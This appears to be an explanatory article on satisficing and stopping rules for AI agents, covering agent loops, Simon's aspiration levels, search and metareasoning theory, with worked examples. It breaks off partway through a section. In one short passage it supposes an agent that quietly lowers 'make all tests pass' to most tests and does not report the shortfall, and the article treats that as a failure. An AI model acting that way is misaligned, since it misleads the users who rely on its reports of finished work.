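# Satisficing in AI agents: whether a system can be built to know when to stop and when a result is good enough

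## How AI agents work, and what satisficing means

Satisficing means looking through the options until one is good enough, then taking it and stopping the search. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, introduced the term in the 1950s by combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He wanted a name for what people and firms do when they have too little time, information or computing power to find the best option. Deciding well under such limits is called bounded rationality. Maximizing, the alternative to satisficing, means choosing the option with the highest expected score among all those considered.

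An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly reasoning, calling tools and reading the results until something stops it. Some researchers argue that current agents cannot satisfice, because developers train them to maximize a score and then rely mostly on budgets (fixed limits on steps, tokens, time or money) to stop them. Whether this argument is right depends on how agents run and what Simon's term "satisficing" covers.

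### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the model handles as a number. The model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs its tool calls, sets its limits and can end its run.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a command to run, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, so the next reply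 can take the result into account. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until a reply contains no tool call.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn (one pass through the loop), the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in plain text, and the run ends because that reply contains no tool call.

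The developer can also end a run by capping the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped this example after the model read the files but before it repaired anything. Without a cap, the loop continues until the model stops on its own. Anthropic considers that fine for well-scoped tasks but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run long. Such a request has no clear end point like passing tests, because a codebase can always be improved. Anthropic recommends a budget as the default for agents in production.

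Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the work is any good. Any reply without a tool call ends the run, whether the agent reports success, admits failure or, as Bolin notes, asks the user a follow-up question. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so during long runs the harness occasionally replaces older history with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. The agent could therefore lose an instruction about how good the result has to be partway through the job.

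In computer science, an agent's policy is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does next. Stopping is one of the actions a policy can select, as is calling a tool. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts the policies of language-model agents with those of older automatic systems. For a program that keeps a cluster of servers in a desired state, a developer writes the policy beforehand, and an engineer can inspect it before the program runs. A language-model agent works out its course of action while it runs, so its stopping point is not specified in advance unless somebody adds a rule for it.

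Much of the policy comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring attempts less likely. Ending an attempt is part of that behaviour, so this training also changes when the model stops, even if nobody intended this.

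### Simon's definition

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon traced the formal theory to two papers, from 1955 and 1956. The earlier paper starts from the model of choice that economists then used, in which a chooser has a set of alternatives. Each alternative *a* may lead to several outcomes *s*, each with a probability P(*s*) and a value V(*s*). The expected score of *a* is the sum of P(*s*) × V(*s*) over its possible outcomes, and a maximizer picks the alternative with the highest score.

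In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon objected that this requires too much of the chooser, who must put a definite value on every outcome, rank all outcomes consistently and know the probabilities. He found no evidence that people carry out such computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed letting V take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The chooser then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which requires no probabilities. The standard an outcome must reach to count as satisfactory is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. When alternatives come up one after another, the chooser takes the first satisfactory one.

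Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An obvious objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory, yet a seller would prefer $25,000. One of Simon's answers is that offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller may never get to choose between the two prices. Another is that if extra money matters less and less to the seller beyond a certain point, a score with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a fair approximation to a finer one.

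Satisficing can save an enormous amount of computation. Simon tried it on two chess positions from the middle of a game. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By searching for a good move rather than the best one, he cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100. He later made this kind of search central to his account of artificial intelligence. In *Artificial intelligence*, Simon (1995) wrote that people solve badly defined problems with little computation by using heuristics and giving up any guarantee that the search is complete or the solution optimal. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that leaves out part of the information by design, and satisficing is one of the best known.

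Simon states the rule most plainly in his Nobel lecture. The decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to look for, then chooses the first one found that meets it, which also ends the search. Some economists argue that this rule is just optimization with the cost of searching included, and Simon himself worked out conditions under which the two coincide.

### A worked example

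Suppose four options score 5, 7, 9 and 8, in that order, and the standard is 7. A satisficer rejects the 5, accepts the 7 and stops. A maximizer examines all four and takes the 9. The satisficer ends up with a score two points lower but makes two fewer examinations. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the resources each examination uses, which this example doesn't specify.

Both parts of the definition matter. A program that scored all four options and then chose the one that scored 7 because it met the standard would search as much as a maximizer but end up with the satisficer's result.

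Changing the standard, with the list left as it is, gives the following.

| Standard | Options examined | Option taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5, 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 5, 7, 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 5, 7, 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 5, 7, 9, 8 | none |

With a standard of 8 or 9, the satisficer chooses the same option as the maximizer. The only difference is that it stops before examining the 8 at the end of the list. With a standard of 10, it chooses nothing. Simon accepted that his procedure does not guarantee a solution, and he described two remedies, lowering the aspiration level or looking for more alternatives.

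A satisficer is indifferent to how far an option exceeds its standard. Had the second option scored 70 instead of 7, the satisficer would have taken it just the same. This indifference appeals to people who worry about machines pursuing a score without limit, but it is also the main drawback, because a satisficer gives no weight to real improvements above the standard.

The result also depends on the order of search. If the 8 comes first, the satisficer takes it. If every order of the four options is equally likely, a satisficer with a standard of 7 gets an average score of 8 after an average of 1.25 examinations, while the maximizer always gets 9 after four. Outside events determine the order in which a house seller receives offers. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict which of several routes to checkmate a chess player would find first. A language-model agent is more like the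 chess player, because it examines ideas in the order in which the model produces them. If its early ideas meet its standard, a satisficing agent's result can be no better than those ideas.

Satisficing can also handle several criteria that share no common unit. Simon considered someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no single scale for adding them up. His rule sets a separate level for each criterion and accepts an option only if it reaches all of them. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) applies the rule to a traveller booking a hotel room for a conference. The room must cost less than $150, be within five miles of the venue, have at least three stars and include a continental breakfast. The traveller considers rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four requirements.

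This traveller treats rooms at $149, $100 and $1 alike. A rewards programme makes no difference, because it is not on the list. The traveller rejects a hotel without breakfast, even if it is so cheap that the savings would pay for the best breakfast in town, because a surplus on one criterion cannot make up for a shortfall on another. So the traveller may turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one near the top of the price range. Thorstad still thinks satisficing is a rational procedure in many settings, because it produces decent decisions with reasonable effort. But a rational procedure can produce a choice that the traveller would reverse after a moment's thought.

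A satisficer with a separate standard for each criterion can't let a strength on one make up for a shortfall on another, but it could use a single score instead. If the traveller combined price, distance, stars and breakfast into one score and took the first room to reach, say, 7 out of 10, a low price could again make up for distance. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) draws the same contrast between Simon's list of levels and standard reinforcement learning, which assumes an agent maximizes one number. For an agent's designer, separate standards suit requirements that no other benefit should outweigh, such as leaving a customer's data intact, but they suit convenience and price much less well.

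### Three reasons to stop

An agent whose task is to make a web page load in under two seconds might stop for quite different reasons.

The agent may meet its goal, for example when the page loads in 1.8 seconds. This is satisficing in the strict sense, and it requires a standard and a way to check the result against it.

An agent may also stop because more effort may not be worth it. Suppose that after an hour of work the page loads in 2.1 seconds, and the only idea left is to rewrite the whole site. An agent that stops here has missed its standard but may still have made a sensible choice. If another quick fix had been available, the same reasoning could have led it to continue well past the standard, to 1.2 seconds. The agent needs to estimate how much effort further work would take and how much it would gain, but it doesn't necessarily need an aspiration level. Deciding how much to think,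 and about what, is called metareasoning. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple* (2026) describes an agent that removes every conceivable risk on a trivial task as ignoring the effort its own deliberation takes. The paper measures this waste by dividing the resources the agent used by the minimum that would have been enough, and adds that economizing doesn't always mean doing less.

Finally, the agent may not be permitted to continue. The next step might require changes to a live database that the agent isn't authorized to make, the budget may have run out, or a person may have pressed cancel. Foster stresses that being able to delete a database is not the same as being authorized to delete it. This reason to stop applies regardless of how good the result is or how much another hour of work would improve it. Harnesses have explicit codes for many such cases. Strands Agents, a toolkit for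 building agents, has one for cancellation from outside and others for limits on turns and tokens. The model can also abstain, which means that it explicitly declines to act or asks for clarification because acting would be wrong or unjustified.

These reasons are easy to confuse because the runs can look the same from outside. "The page is fast enough" and "the rest isn't worth doing" are both replies without a tool call, so either one ends the loop in the same way. A prohibition does not always end a run. According to Anthropic, when the harness blocks a tool call, the model gets a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The run ends only if the model reports that it could not proceed. An agent may therefore be good at recognizing a finished job and still be poor at stopping when an action is blocked.

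Stopping is evidence-driven when an agent stops because of what its results so far show. This includes stopping because it has met the goal or because it judges that further effort would be a waste, provided it bases the decision on its results, but not stopping because it has run out of budget.

### Where a stopping rule can sit

A stopping rule is the condition for ending a search, a line of reasoning or a task. In an agent, it can be part of the network, the procedure that picks actions, or the harness.

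In the test-fixing example, the stopping rule was in the network. After the tests passed, the model's weights made a closing message more probable than another tool call. No line of code contains the condition, so an engineer can only infer it from the model's behaviour or by examining the network's internals. Both training and the wording of the request can change the rule.

Some systems add a step between the network and the action. The network proposes several candidate actions, and a program scores them and picks one. If the program scores them all and takes the highest, the system maximizes. If it scores them one at a time and takes the first to reach a set standard, the system satisfices. The network is the same in both cases, so an engineer can quickly change the rule without retraining it. The weak point is the scoring, since a poor candidate will pass if the program scores it too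 high.

Rules in the harness range from crude to fairly elaborate. Caps on turns and spending are crude, and a spending cap is also inexact. Anthropic's harness compares spending with the cap after each reply arrives, so a run can overshoot by the price of that reply, plus whatever helper agents spend in the meantime. Foster would like agents to reason about their resources, spending more on a valuable goal and simplifying their approach as money runs short. For an ordinary program, termination is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed," so operating systems offer nothing like this.

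A harness can also apply a standard of quality. *Loop engineering* (Anthropic, 2026) defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command for setting one. The user states a condition, for instance that every part of a program compiles against a new interface and the tests pass. According to Anthropic, a model checks after each turn whether the condition holds, and if it does not, the agent starts another turn instead of handing control back to the user. The loop ends when the checking model judges the condition met or impossible to meet, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix. This comes close to Simon's rule, with an aspiration level set by the user. The network itself need not have such a rule, because the harness keeps the agent working when the network would otherwise have stopped. A claim that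 an agent can or cannot satisfice should therefore specify whether it is about the network alone or the whole system.

One system can also combine several rules. An agent might take the first acceptable hotel room, compare every available price for an expensive flight, and refuse to book anything that needs a passport number it was not given. Cognitive diversity is this variety in decision procedures, and it can exist within one system or across many. Thorstad reports wide agreement that people with limited time and computing power should sometimes decide with a toolbox of heuristics, which is diversity within one decision maker. Diversity across many agents would mean that some satisfice while others maximize or follow another rule. A hundred copies of one model that give different answers because of random sampling are not cognitively diverse, since they all use the same procedure.

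## Stopping because more effort is not worth its cost

Some economists argue that Simon's rule is just optimization that counts the effort of searching against the result. If so, the aspiration level is the solution to a maximization problem, and an agent would need no separate mechanism for deciding when to stop, only a score that penalizes its own effort.

### The price of one more look

Suppose a searcher sees offers one at a time, each look costs *c*, and the best offer so far is *x*. Another look helps only if the new offer is higher than *x*, so the expected gain is the average amount by which a new offer exceeds *x*, counting the gain as zero when the offer is lower. The searcher should look again while this gain is larger than *c* and stop once it is smaller. The reservation value is the *x* at which the expected gain equals *c*.

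If offers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a new offer beats *x* with probability 1 − *x*, and the average margin when it does is (1 − *x*)/2. The expected gain is the product, (1 − *x*)²/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *x* = 1 − √(2*c*).

With a cost of 0.02 per look, the reservation value is 0.8. One offer in five exceeds this, so the search takes five looks on average and costs 0.10. The accepted offer lies between 0.8 and 1 and averages 0.9, which leaves an average net payoff of 0.8. This equals the reservation value because a searcher holding an offer of 0.8 is indifferent between keeping it and searching on.

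Other standards do worse at the same cost per look:

| Standard | Average looks | Average offer taken | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

A standard of 0.7 loses less than 0.02, while a standard of 0.9 loses 0.05 and one of 0.95 loses more than a quarter of the payoff. In this example, a rough guess loses little as long as it errs on the low side.

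The calculation covers only the next look, which is enough here because the offers always come from the same distribution and the searcher keeps the best one so far. A look that isn't worth its cost now therefore won't be worth it later.

### Options that differ in cost and promise

Real options are rarely interchangeable. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a version of the search problem in which each option is a closed box with its own opening cost and distribution of rewards. The searcher, Pandora, may open boxes in any order and keeps one reward when she stops. Weitzman gave each box a reservation price *z*, the level at which the expected excess of its reward over *z* equals the cost of opening it. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best reward so far is above the reservation price of every box still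 closed.

The best option to try first can be one with a lower average payoff. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and safer, and its average saving is higher (77.5 against 48). If we ignore the delays and interest that Weitzman included, alpha's reservation price solves 15 = 0.5 × (100 − *z*), which gives 70. Omega's solves 20 = 0.2 × (240 − *z*), which gives 140. The firm should therefore start with omega and develop alpha only if omega fails. That plan is worth 78 on average, against 75 for the best plan that starts with alpha. With delays and interest, starting with omega is still better, but the gap shrinks to 56.3 against 55.9.

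*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a case of this kind by considering what the searcher would do after opening the first box. A searcher who starts with the safe box should open the risky one, omega, whatever the safe box contained. Only starting with omega can end the search early, because the searcher can stop if it succeeds. For the same reason, a box's poor outcomes don't affect when to open it, while a larger spread among its good outcomes means it should be opened earlier.

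In Weitzman's model, the standard for stopping also falls as the search goes on, because the searcher opens the most promising boxes first. This decline is a normal part of an optimal search, whereas Simon treated a lower aspiration level as a remedy for a search that had failed.

If all the boxes offer the same prize and differ only in their chance of success *p* and cost *c*, the rule reduces to opening the box with the highest *p*/*c*. An agent looking for the cause of a crash should try a one-minute check with a 10 per cent chance of finding it before a ten-minute check with a 50 per cent chance.

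Weitzman warned that his rule does not generalize easily. It assumes independent rewards, and without independence the optimal strategy could be very complicated. Independence is a poor assumption for a language-model agent, because its drafts come from the same model. If three drafts misread the task in the same way, a fourth probably will too. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped another assumption by letting the searcher take a box without opening it, and found that both the search order and the stopping rule can change. A coding agent has the same option whenever it can submit a change without running the tests.

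### When there is no going back

The secretary problem removes the cost per look and the known distribution. An employer who wants to hire the single best of *n* candidates interviews them in random order, can only rank the ones seen so far, and must accept or reject each on the spot.

The best strategy is to reject the first *r* candidates and then hire the first one who is better than all of them. If the best candidate comes in position *i*, after the first *r*, the employer hires her only if the best of the *i* − 1 earlier candidates was among the first *r*, because otherwise the search would already have ended. This has probability *r*/(*i* − 1). If *x* is the share of candidates rejected at the start, the chance of hiring the best candidate, averaged over all positions, approaches *x* ln(1/*x*) as the number of candidates grows. This is highest at *x* = 1/e, about 37 per cent, where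 the chance of success is also about 37 per cent. With 100 candidates, the employer rejects the first 37 and interviews about 74 on average.

The 37 per cent rule resembles satisficing in its method but not in its goal. The employer takes the first candidate to meet a standard drawn from experience, but hiring the second-best candidate counts as complete failure. Most agents don't face this problem, since they can usually go back to an earlier draft. They come closer to it when options expire, as air fares do.

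### From searching to thinking

A computation can also count as a look, with the time it takes counted against it. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised a difficulty for expected utility theory, using the example of a bet on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires the bettor to act on everything that follows from what he knows, so he has to work out the digit even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

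Russell and Subramanian report in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a standard called type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Type I rationality, the classical kind, ignores those costs.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a quantity that a program could estimate, the value of computation. It is the expected improvement in the final decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all that computing. A program should perform the computation with the highest value and act when none has a positive value. Since "continuing in the best way" is hard to work out, they also used a one-step version, which treats each computation as if it were the last:

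value of one computation = expected value of deciding after it − value of deciding now − its cost

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small problem. An agent must predict whether a price will go up or down, and gets +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Each round of thinking yields one piece of evidence for "up" or "down". The agent keeps a count for each side, and its probability for "up" is the "up" count divided by the total.

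Suppose both counts start at one and each round of thinking subtracts 0.02 from the payoff. Deciding at once is worth 0, because the agent is right half the time. After one piece of evidence, the counts are 2 to 1, so the agent is right with probability 2/3 and deciding is worth 1/3. The first round gives a net gain of 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.31, so the agent should think.

In the second round, the new evidence agrees with the old with probability 2/3, which makes the counts 3 to 1 and deciding worth 1/2. With probability 1/3 it disagrees, which makes the counts level and deciding worth 0. The average is 1/3, which is what deciding was already worth. One more piece of evidence can confirm the agent's answer or produce a tie, but it cannot make the other answer better. The one-step value is −0.02, so the agent stops.

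Stopping there is a mistake, because two further steps are worth taking together even though neither is worth taking alone. If the agent looks once more, and then a third time only if the counts are level, the average value of its decision rises from 0.33 to 0.40. The extra looks cost 0.027 on average, so the agent gives up about 0.04 by stopping.

The one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, and otherwise it stops too soon. Callaway and colleagues trained a stopping rule that also counts longer-run gains. It scored 7 to 36 per cent higher than the one-step rule at every cost where the best policy made more than one observation. An agent debugging a program may work for hours in conditions where the one-step rule would stop too soon, since many of its tests bring no improvement until it finds the cause.

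The one-step rule can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that the rule's assumption fails in general, but they built an Othello program on the rule. The program soundly beat a standard search method that used the same evaluation of positions, while examining significantly fewer positions.

### Choosing the program instead of the thought

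Deciding whether more effort is worthwhile is easier if a program always has some answer ready. An anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. Its performance profile shows how good the answer is at each moment.

Russell and Subramanian gave an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, the agent should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that procedure has an expected quality of only 0.21, because it usually doesn't finish in time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one raises the expected quality to 0.25.

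An agent could in principle work out a new plan of this kind for each decision, as type II rationality seems to require. Russell and Subramanian objected that this planning also takes time and may be harder than the original problem. They proposed bounded optimality instead, which applies to the whole program rather than to each decision. The bounded-optimal program for a machine *M* is the program *l*, among those *M* can run, with the highest expected value V(*l*, *M*, **E**) across the environments **E** in which it will have to work. A chess program may play a poor move in some position and still be bounded-optimal, if no other program the machine can run would do better overall.

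One of Russell and Subramanian's constructions satisfices in Simon's sense while it runs, but its threshold comes from an optimization that the designer did beforehand. It runs a series of programs, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the last, and is meant to work for many different costs of time. It needs information about the actual cost to determine when to stop, so Russell and Subramanian supply an "aspiration level", the quality that a program built for that cost would have reached by its own stopping time. The combined program stops at the first result that is at least as good. To guarantee that it does as well as the specialized program, it needs a machine at least four times as fast.

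Psychologists have applied the same standard to people. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, describes resource rationality as following the algorithm that best balances the value of its actions against the computation needed to choose them. *Resource-rational analysis* presents this as a way to work out which mechanisms the mind uses. Griffiths applies it to people's habit of overestimating the risk of rare disasters such as shark attacks. Someone who judges a risk by imagining a few outcomes will usually miss a rare catastrophe if each outcome comes to mind only as often as it happens. A better method is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter. This exaggerates the probability of disasters, but it makes decisions based on a few examples much more reliable.

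Griffiths also relates bounded optimality to Simon's bounded rationality. Under classical rationality, the rational strategy is the optimal one. Under bounded rationality, that strategy is out of reach, and a range of alternatives remains. Under bounded optimality, the rational strategy is the best of those alternatives. Simon was very reluctant to define bounded rationality, and according to Griffiths he wrote in a letter that the ambiguity was deliberate. On Griffiths's account, satisficing is one of the alternatives, and it is rational only where it does better than the others.

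### What the costed rule needs to know

The reservation value of 0.8 depended on knowing that offers were uniform between 0 and 1, because a searcher needs the distribution to calculate the expected gain from another look. A searcher who doesn't know the distribution at the start can learn about it while searching. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that a rule based on reservation prices remains optimal for a large class of ways of learning. The searcher still needs some initial beliefs and a way to revise them, and an agent starting an unfamiliar task may have little basis for either. Some simple rules do well without any knowledge of the distribution.

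Cost and quality must also be measured on the same scale. In the example, a look cost 0.02 in the same units as the offers. An agent's tokens have a price in dollars, but a clearer summary of a contract or a lower risk of deleting a customer's files has no obvious one. Simon avoids this problem by setting separate levels for salary, climate and prestige. An agent that weighs cost against quality needs an actual rate of exchange between them, and a wrong rate will make it stop too early or too late. An economist could argue that any sensible set of choices implies such a rate, but the agent would still need to know what it is.

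### Deciding how to decide

Even with all this information, working out the rule takes effort. If an agent should account for the effort of searching, it should presumably also account for the effort of calculating how long to search, and then of deciding how carefully to calculate this.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) challenges economists who explain imperfect choices by saying that better ones take too much effort to find, but then assume that people choose the perfect procedure for making them. He imagines someone offered a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The person could choose immediately or try to work out whether the number is prime. He could also first check whether his calculator can handle the number, or buy a book of algorithms. Each added option creates more uncertainty about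 which option is worth the trouble, and this creates further options for resolving that uncertainty.

Deciding how to spend computing time can be harder than the problem that decision is meant to simplify. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best plan is to divide the time between the first two cities, which saves 2.5. With six, it is to spend all the time on the third, which saves 4. Dividing up time in this way is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. The difficulty disappears if each extra hour always saves less than the last, but Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often have a setup phase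 that brings no improvement.

Lipman's own answer is mathematical. He starts with the set of possible actions, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those, and so on. He proves that continuing beyond every finite level eventually produces a set to which another round adds nothing. That set contains all of the person's options, including every way of thinking about them, and the person takes the one that seems best. A limited agent can therefore be consistently described as an optimizer. The proof doesn't give the agent a way to decide what to do, and Lipman does not suppose that anyone thinks through the infinite sequence. Thorstad objects that problems of this kind look less and less like the ones that limited agents face.

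An engineer can avoid the regress by fixing the second level in advance. *Learning to select computations* does this through training. The true value of a computation is hard to calculate, but under fairly mild conditions the benefit of thinking further lies between the benefit of one more step and the benefit of learning everything, which are both easier to estimate. Callaway and colleagues estimate the value by taking a weighted mixture of such quantities and subtracting a penalty for computing. They choose the weights by testing them on thousands of simulated decisions. The agent then only has to apply this formula.

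They also tested whether the rule's benefit outweighs the time it takes to apply. In the test, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation with the learned rule took a few milliseconds, so the manager would have time for at most one fewer simulation over the whole day. In every setting they tried, the manager did better with the rule than by dividing the simulations equally among the cities. The comparison leaves out training time, which makes sense if the agent will use the rule many times. It also assumes that thinking takes much longer than deciding what to think about, and that the agent has an exact model of how its own computations work. Developers can similarly train language models with a penalty for thinking.

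The learned rule can be useful without being perfect. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes the general point that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but that thinking a little about what to compute can work better than either not thinking about it or trying to find the best sequence.

Bounded optimality also stops the regress inside the agent, which only runs its program. The designer still has to find that program among an enormous number of candidates and must know which environments the agent will face. Russell and Subramanian managed this for simple systems such as a mail sorter, but said they had not yet found the best chess program for a small computer. In both approaches, someone outside the agent decides how long to train or how many designs to try, usually by judgment or because the money runs out.

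The philosopher Jon Elster thought that satisficing could end the regress, since at some level a person should simply stop deliberating and do something satisfactory. Thorstad doubts that this helps, because a satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order of search and a way to adjust that aspiration level, and can deliberate about each of them. He proposes judging the decision at each level of deliberation separately. For example, booking a room is one decision and choosing how to look for rooms is another, and each can be right or wrong regardless of the other. A limited agent faces only the first few levels, and at the twelfth the right choice may be not to deliberate at all. This removes the paradox but does not explain how an agent can recognize the level at which it should stop.

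### When the two ideas part

When offers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a satisficer with a standard of 0.8 accepts and rejects the same offers as an optimizer with a search cost of 0.02 per offer. Any standard *t* in that range is optimal for some cost, namely (1 − *t*)²/2. Anyone can therefore describe a satisficer as an optimizer by choosing a cost afterwards that matches its standard. The description is not very informative, because it would also fit a satisficer whose standard had nothing to do with cost.

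The difference appears when circumstances change and the satisficer keeps its standard of 0.8:

| Situation | Optimizer's standard | Optimizer's net payoff | Satisficer's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers from 0 to 1, look costs 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Look costs 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Looks are free | 1 | approaches 1 | 0.9 |
| Offers from 0 to 2, look costs 0.02 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.37 |
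| Offers from 0 to 0.5, look costs 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 | search never ends |

In the last case Simon's satisficer would lower its standard, and in several of the others a satisficer that adjusts well may come close to the optimizer. But the optimizer changes its standard as soon as it learns of a new price, while a satisficer that adjusts only to its search results has to wait for successes or failures.

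The philosopher Michael Slote described a seller who asks a satisfactory price for her house although she could get more with no extra delay or uncertainty. A rule that stops only when more effort is not worth its cost cannot account for her choice, because the improvement is free. Thorstad thinks she is irrational, since she could at least give the extra money to charity. He accepts satisficing as a way of making decisions, but he judges both decisions and ways of making them by whether they are the best available. On this view, satisficing is justified only when it is the best way to decide. A designer might have a reason to satisfice that does not depend on the cost of effort if they want an agent to leave a free improvement alone, perhaps because the score it would raise is only a rough guide to what people want.

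## Where an aspiration level comes from and how it changes

A satisficer needs a standard before it can recognize an acceptable option. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, argue that choosing this standard well requires searching for the best option, which is the work satisficers hope to avoid. If the standard is too low, the chooser gives up quality needlessly, and if it is too high, no option qualifies. To set a standard that is both demanding and attainable, the chooser has to know roughly what is possible, and learning that takes the same search.

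This objection doesn't apply to some standards, because they come from what the result is for. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give the example of a foraging animal that needs enough energy to survive the night. That amount doesn't depend on how much food the richest patch holds. Similarly, if an agent has to make a web page load in under two seconds, the limit stays the same however fast the page could be. The objection matters more when someone asks for a good summary or a fair price, because "good" and "fair" depend partly on what is available.

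### Raising and lowering the level

In Simon's account, the aspiration level falls after a failed search and rises when the chooser finds satisfactory alternatives easily. He expected these adjustments to leave only a few satisfactory alternatives while making it likely that at least one exists. The chooser thus learns what is possible from the search itself.

A simple version of this rule can do well. The searcher lowers the level by a small step after every offer that misses it and raises it by four such steps after every offer that meets it. Over many searches, the level settles where one offer in five meets it, because the rises and falls then cancel out. For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, that level is 0.8, which is the best standard when each look reduces the payoff by 0.02. If the range of offers changes, the level changes with it. The table adds this searcher, once its level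 has settled, to the earlier comparison of net payoffs.

| Offers | Level fixed at 0.8 | Adjusting level | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| From 0 to 2 | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.72 |
| From 0 to 0.5 | search never ends | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The adjusting searcher comes within 0.02 of the optimizer in every row without knowing the range of the offers. It does worse when the price of looking changes. The price doesn't affect how often offers meet the level, so the level doesn't change and the searcher earns no more than one with a fixed level. Somebody also had to choose the four-to-one ratio, which determines how long the searcher looks on average. Stirling and colleagues could fairly reply that this only moves the arbitrary choice from the level to the ratio. But the same ratio works for all three ranges of offers, while a fixed level of 0.8 works well for only one.

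An agent also needs practice to use the rule. It can learn what a good answer looks like by answering thousands of similar customer requests, but on a single unusual task it has only its own attempts to learn from.

Lowering the aspiration level is sometimes a mistake. If a user asks an agent to make all the tests pass, and the agent finds this hard and settles for most of them, it has failed at the task and may not report the failure. The level can change with experience when it reflects what the chooser hopes to get, but it should stay fixed when it reflects what somebody needs, and an agent that can't meet it should say so. A designer therefore has to decide which levels the agent may adjust.

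Stirling and colleagues prefer to drop aspiration levels. In their theory, an option is good enough if its benefits at least make up for its costs, and if no other option offers more benefit without costing more, or costs less without offering less. The first condition looks at one option at a time, so it needs no outside standard, but it does need benefits and costs in the same units. The second condition requires comparing each option with all the others, which takes most of the effort that satisficing was meant to save. Several options usually pass both conditions, and the chooser then has to pick among them based on temperament or budget.

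### One goal: Risk-sensitive Satisficing

Under Simon's rule, an agent takes the first satisfactory option and stops searching. In many problems, though, an option's quality shows only after several tries. One example is a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions with unknown average payoffs and learns only about the actions it tries. A team faces this problem when it handles each support request with one of several prompts and then sees whether the customer was happy.

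Risk-sensitive Satisficing is a rule for such problems that one of the authors of *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Tatsuji Takahashi, developed with others over the past decade. It gives each action a value and always picks the action with the highest one:

value of an action = its share of past trials × (its average payoff − the aspiration level)

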